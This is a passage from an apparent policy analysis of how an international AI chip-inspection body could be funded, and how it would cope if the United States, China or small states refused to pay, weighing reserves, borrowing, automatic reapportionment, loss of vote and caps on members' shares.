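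Some chips would not appear on any bill. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. At the same rate, the charge on those chips would be $2.9 million to $16 million a year. The charge is only about 0.03% of a chip's price each year, too small to be anyone's main reason for hiding chips. But the body would need the money before it could start counting, so it would have to rely on unchecked declarations from the states it was supposed to inspect.

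The shares also change quickly, so a three-year scale like the UN's would soon be out of date. According to Banyan Hill, the United States received 60% to 63% of new AI computing each year from 2022 to 2024 and 78% in the first half of 2026. If the founders want to charge by computing, they would do better to start on the regular scale and switch once inspectors have produced a count that members accept.

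### Three refusals

If the refusing states owe a fraction s of the budget, the other states' bills must rise by s/(1 − s) to replace the money. The increase grows faster than the shortfall, from 28% when 22% of the budget is missing to 100% when half is.

The reserve in the last column would cover the gap for two years without raising anyone's bill. The ten small payers are those with the largest bills among the least developed countries, including Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Uganda.

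| Who refuses | Scale | Gap each year | Rise in the others' bills | Reserve for two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Regular | $44 million | 28% | $88 million |
| United States | Peacekeeping | $52 million | 35% | $105 million |
| United States | Computing | $144 million | 257% | $288 million |
| United States and China | Regular | $84 million | 72% | $168 million |
| United States and China | Peacekeeping | $100 million | 100% | $200 million |
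| United States and China | Computing | $164 million | 456% | $328 million |
| Ten small payers | Regular | $192,000 | 0.1% | $384,000 |
| Ten small payers | Peacekeeping | $19,200 | 0.01% | $38,400 |
| Ten small payers | Computing | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

Refusals by small payers would hardly affect the budget. If all 45 countries in the lowest level of the peacekeeping scale refused to pay, the gap on the regular scale would be under $400,000, so the body could afford to be generous with members in real difficulty. Curl describes how CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, suspended Greece's fees during the country's debt crisis instead of expelling it.

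A state that owes little can still matter a great deal to inspectors. Malaysia would owe $652,000 on the regular scale, but Epoch AI found a pattern in trade data consistent with more than $3 billion worth of chips reaching China through Malaysia illegally. The body could easily replace Malaysia's money, but not its customs records or access to its data centres.

The reserves in the table are too small if other members pay late. Suppose the United States pays nothing, China pays at the end of October, as it did at the UN in 2025, and everyone else pays on 1 January. On the regular scale, the body starts the year with $116 million and runs out before the end of July. By the time China's payment arrives in the second year, the body has needed $95 million from its reserve instead of $88 million. Other members would not all pay on 1 January, so $100 million is a safer target.

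The percentages for the computing scale also overstate the burden on Spain. If both large countries refused and the others covered the gap, Spain's bill would rise more than fivefold, but only to $3.9 million, about what it would owe on the regular scale with nobody refusing. On the regular scale, the same double refusal would raise Spain's bill to $6.5 million. The remaining members would have to pay $200 million in either case. On the computing scale, more of it would fall to countries that host many chips for their size, perhaps including the Gulf states, and their governments would face the same sudden increase from a higher starting point.

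These calculations assume that the body's work stays the same, which is doubtful because a government that refuses to pay may well refuse to admit inspectors. In the sample budget, staff and monitoring devices cost $105 million. Suppose those costs follow the number of chips under inspection, while the other $95 million is fixed. If the United States and China both withdrew their money and closed their data centres to inspectors, 18% of the world's AI computing would be left to check, and the body would need about $114 million. The other members already pay $116 million on the regular scale, so the budget would balance, but the body would have lost most of its purpose. It might also have to spend more on satellite pictures and sales records to monitor the two countries.

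The hardest case financially is a member that stops paying but still admits inspectors, perhaps because it wants inspections of its rival to continue. If the United States did this, the body would have to inspect 72% of the world's AI computing without American money, or stop those inspections and give the United States an excuse to leave.

### What each design choice would cost

The table below takes one case, an American refusal on the regular scale that lasts two years and leaves $88 million unpaid.

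| Choice | How much of the gap it covers | Cost to the paying members | Who would resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reserve | all | $88 million, paid in advance | finance ministries |
| Borrowing | all | about $11 million a year for ten years | lenders, and members that dislike paying for past years |
| Automatic reapportionment | all | $44 million a year while the refusal lasts | China, Japan, Germany |
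| Loss of vote | none directly | nothing | the refusing state |
| Loss of access to findings | none directly | nothing in money, but perhaps the inspections themselves | the refusing state and its allies |
| 10% cap on any member's share | cuts it to $40 million | $44 million every year, even if nobody refuses | Japan, Germany and other middle-sized payers |

A reserve of $88 million would cover about 23 weeks of spending, while the UN's $250 million working capital fund covered less than four weeks of its regular budget in 2025. Members advance money to that fund in proportion to their shares of the regular budget, and they keep a claim on what they advance. When Brazil's share fell in 2025, the UN reduced its advance by $1.5 million. A similar rule might reassure finance ministries that dislike leaving money idle. Fees could also help fill the reserve, but Curl estimates that compulsory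 audits of about 45 AI companies would bring in around $10 million a year, so filling it from those fees alone would take almost nine years.

If the United States never paid anything, the other members would have to build the reserve themselves, at a cost of 56% of a year's dues. An escrow account like Iraq's, with two years' dues from every member, would hold $400 million, far more than a shared reserve, but the United States' own deposit would cover an American refusal. The drawback is that the United States would owe $132 million in its first year, and a Congress that hesitates over $44 million would probably balk at three times as much.

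A reserve also gives a government less leverage when it withholds money to force reforms, because the inspectors can carry on for two years without that money. But a government that wants the body to close can wait until the reserve runs out.

Borrowing means members don't have to pay in advance. If the body borrowed $88 million at 4% interest and repaid it over ten years, it would pay about $10.8 million a year, including about $20 million in interest over the whole period. That would add 7% to the bills of the members still paying. But lenders would want to know who would guarantee the debt, and they would be reluctant to lend to a body whose largest member has just defaulted. Objecting states could also refuse to pay their share of the repayments, as happened with the UN's peacekeeping bonds. Borrowing makes most sense for covering a few months of late payment by members that always pay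 in the end.

Under automatic reapportionment, the other members would receive a supplementary bill as soon as a payment was overdue, with no vote that could block it. The OPCW already does something like this for states that never joined, and other treaty bodies do it on a larger scale. The United States is outside the biodiversity treaty, and the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Contribution table for the General Trust Fund for the Convention, 2025–2026* (2025) shows Algeria's share rising from 0.087% on the UN scale to 0.113%, an increase of about 30%. More states are outside the treaty's biosafety protocol, where Brazil's share rises by 53% (Convention on Biological Diversity, 2025). So governments accept increases of this size, but on small sums. Algeria's bill for 2026 is about $17,000.

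The sums would be harder to ignore for an AI body. If the 22% ceiling still applied, China's bill could rise only from $40 million to $44 million, and the other members' bills would have to rise by 34%. Japan alone would owe another $4.8 million. The Chinese government would find it awkward to explain why it was covering even a small part of an American debt. Refusals could also spread, because each one would raise the remaining members' bills and give them more reason to stop paying. If China followed the United States, the remaining bills would be 72% above their original level, and if Japan then stopped paying too, they would be 96% above it.

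Taking away a member's vote costs nothing, but under a two-year limit like Article 19's, the United States would keep its vote until about the time an $88 million reserve ran out. A one-year limit would put at least some pressure on the United States while the body still had money.

Curl suggests penalties closer to an AI organisation's work, such as suspending access to its reports, model evaluations or emergency assistance. Losing this access should worry a large power more than losing one vote, because the findings would include evidence about its rival's data centres. But the United States and China could fall back on national intelligence, which Baker and colleagues count as a verification method in its own right and which those two states have more of than anyone else. Small states would have no replacement. A larger problem is that the American government would almost certainly send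 inspectors home if they kept visiting American sites and reporting to China but told the United States nothing about Chinese ones. The body could withhold detailed technical reports from a state that has not paid and still pass on urgent warnings, which everyone needs.

Capping each member's share would limit the harm from any single refusal, but a reserve is cheaper unless refusals are frequent. With a 10% cap, the United States and China would each owe $20 million, and a refusal by both would leave a gap of $40 million instead of $84 million. The other members, however, would pay $160 million in an ordinary year instead of $116 million. That extra $44 million is about half the gap a double refusal would leave without the cap, and they would pay it every year even if nobody refused. The cap would reduce the reserve needed for a joint refusal by $88 million, but the other members would pay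 that much extra within two years.

A cap would defeat most of the purpose of the computing scale. With a 22% ceiling, the United States and China would each pay 22% and all other states together would pay 56%, almost the same as on the UN's regular scale. The founders cannot charge the United States for 72% of the work and also keep the body funded if it refuses to pay.

The cheapest protection against an American refusal is probably a mix of automatic increases in other members' bills and a reserve. If members agreed in advance that their bills could rise by up to 15% to cover a default, the increase would bring in $23 million a year on the regular scale, about half of the missing $44 million. A reserve of $41 million would cover the rest for two years. If China refused as well and the body tried to keep its full programme, the same arrangement would last only about seven months. Protecting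 the full programme against both refusals for two years would take a reserve of $133 million, more than the other members' combined dues for a year. They seem unlikely to pay that much to keep inspectors ready for data centres in two countries that might no longer let them in.
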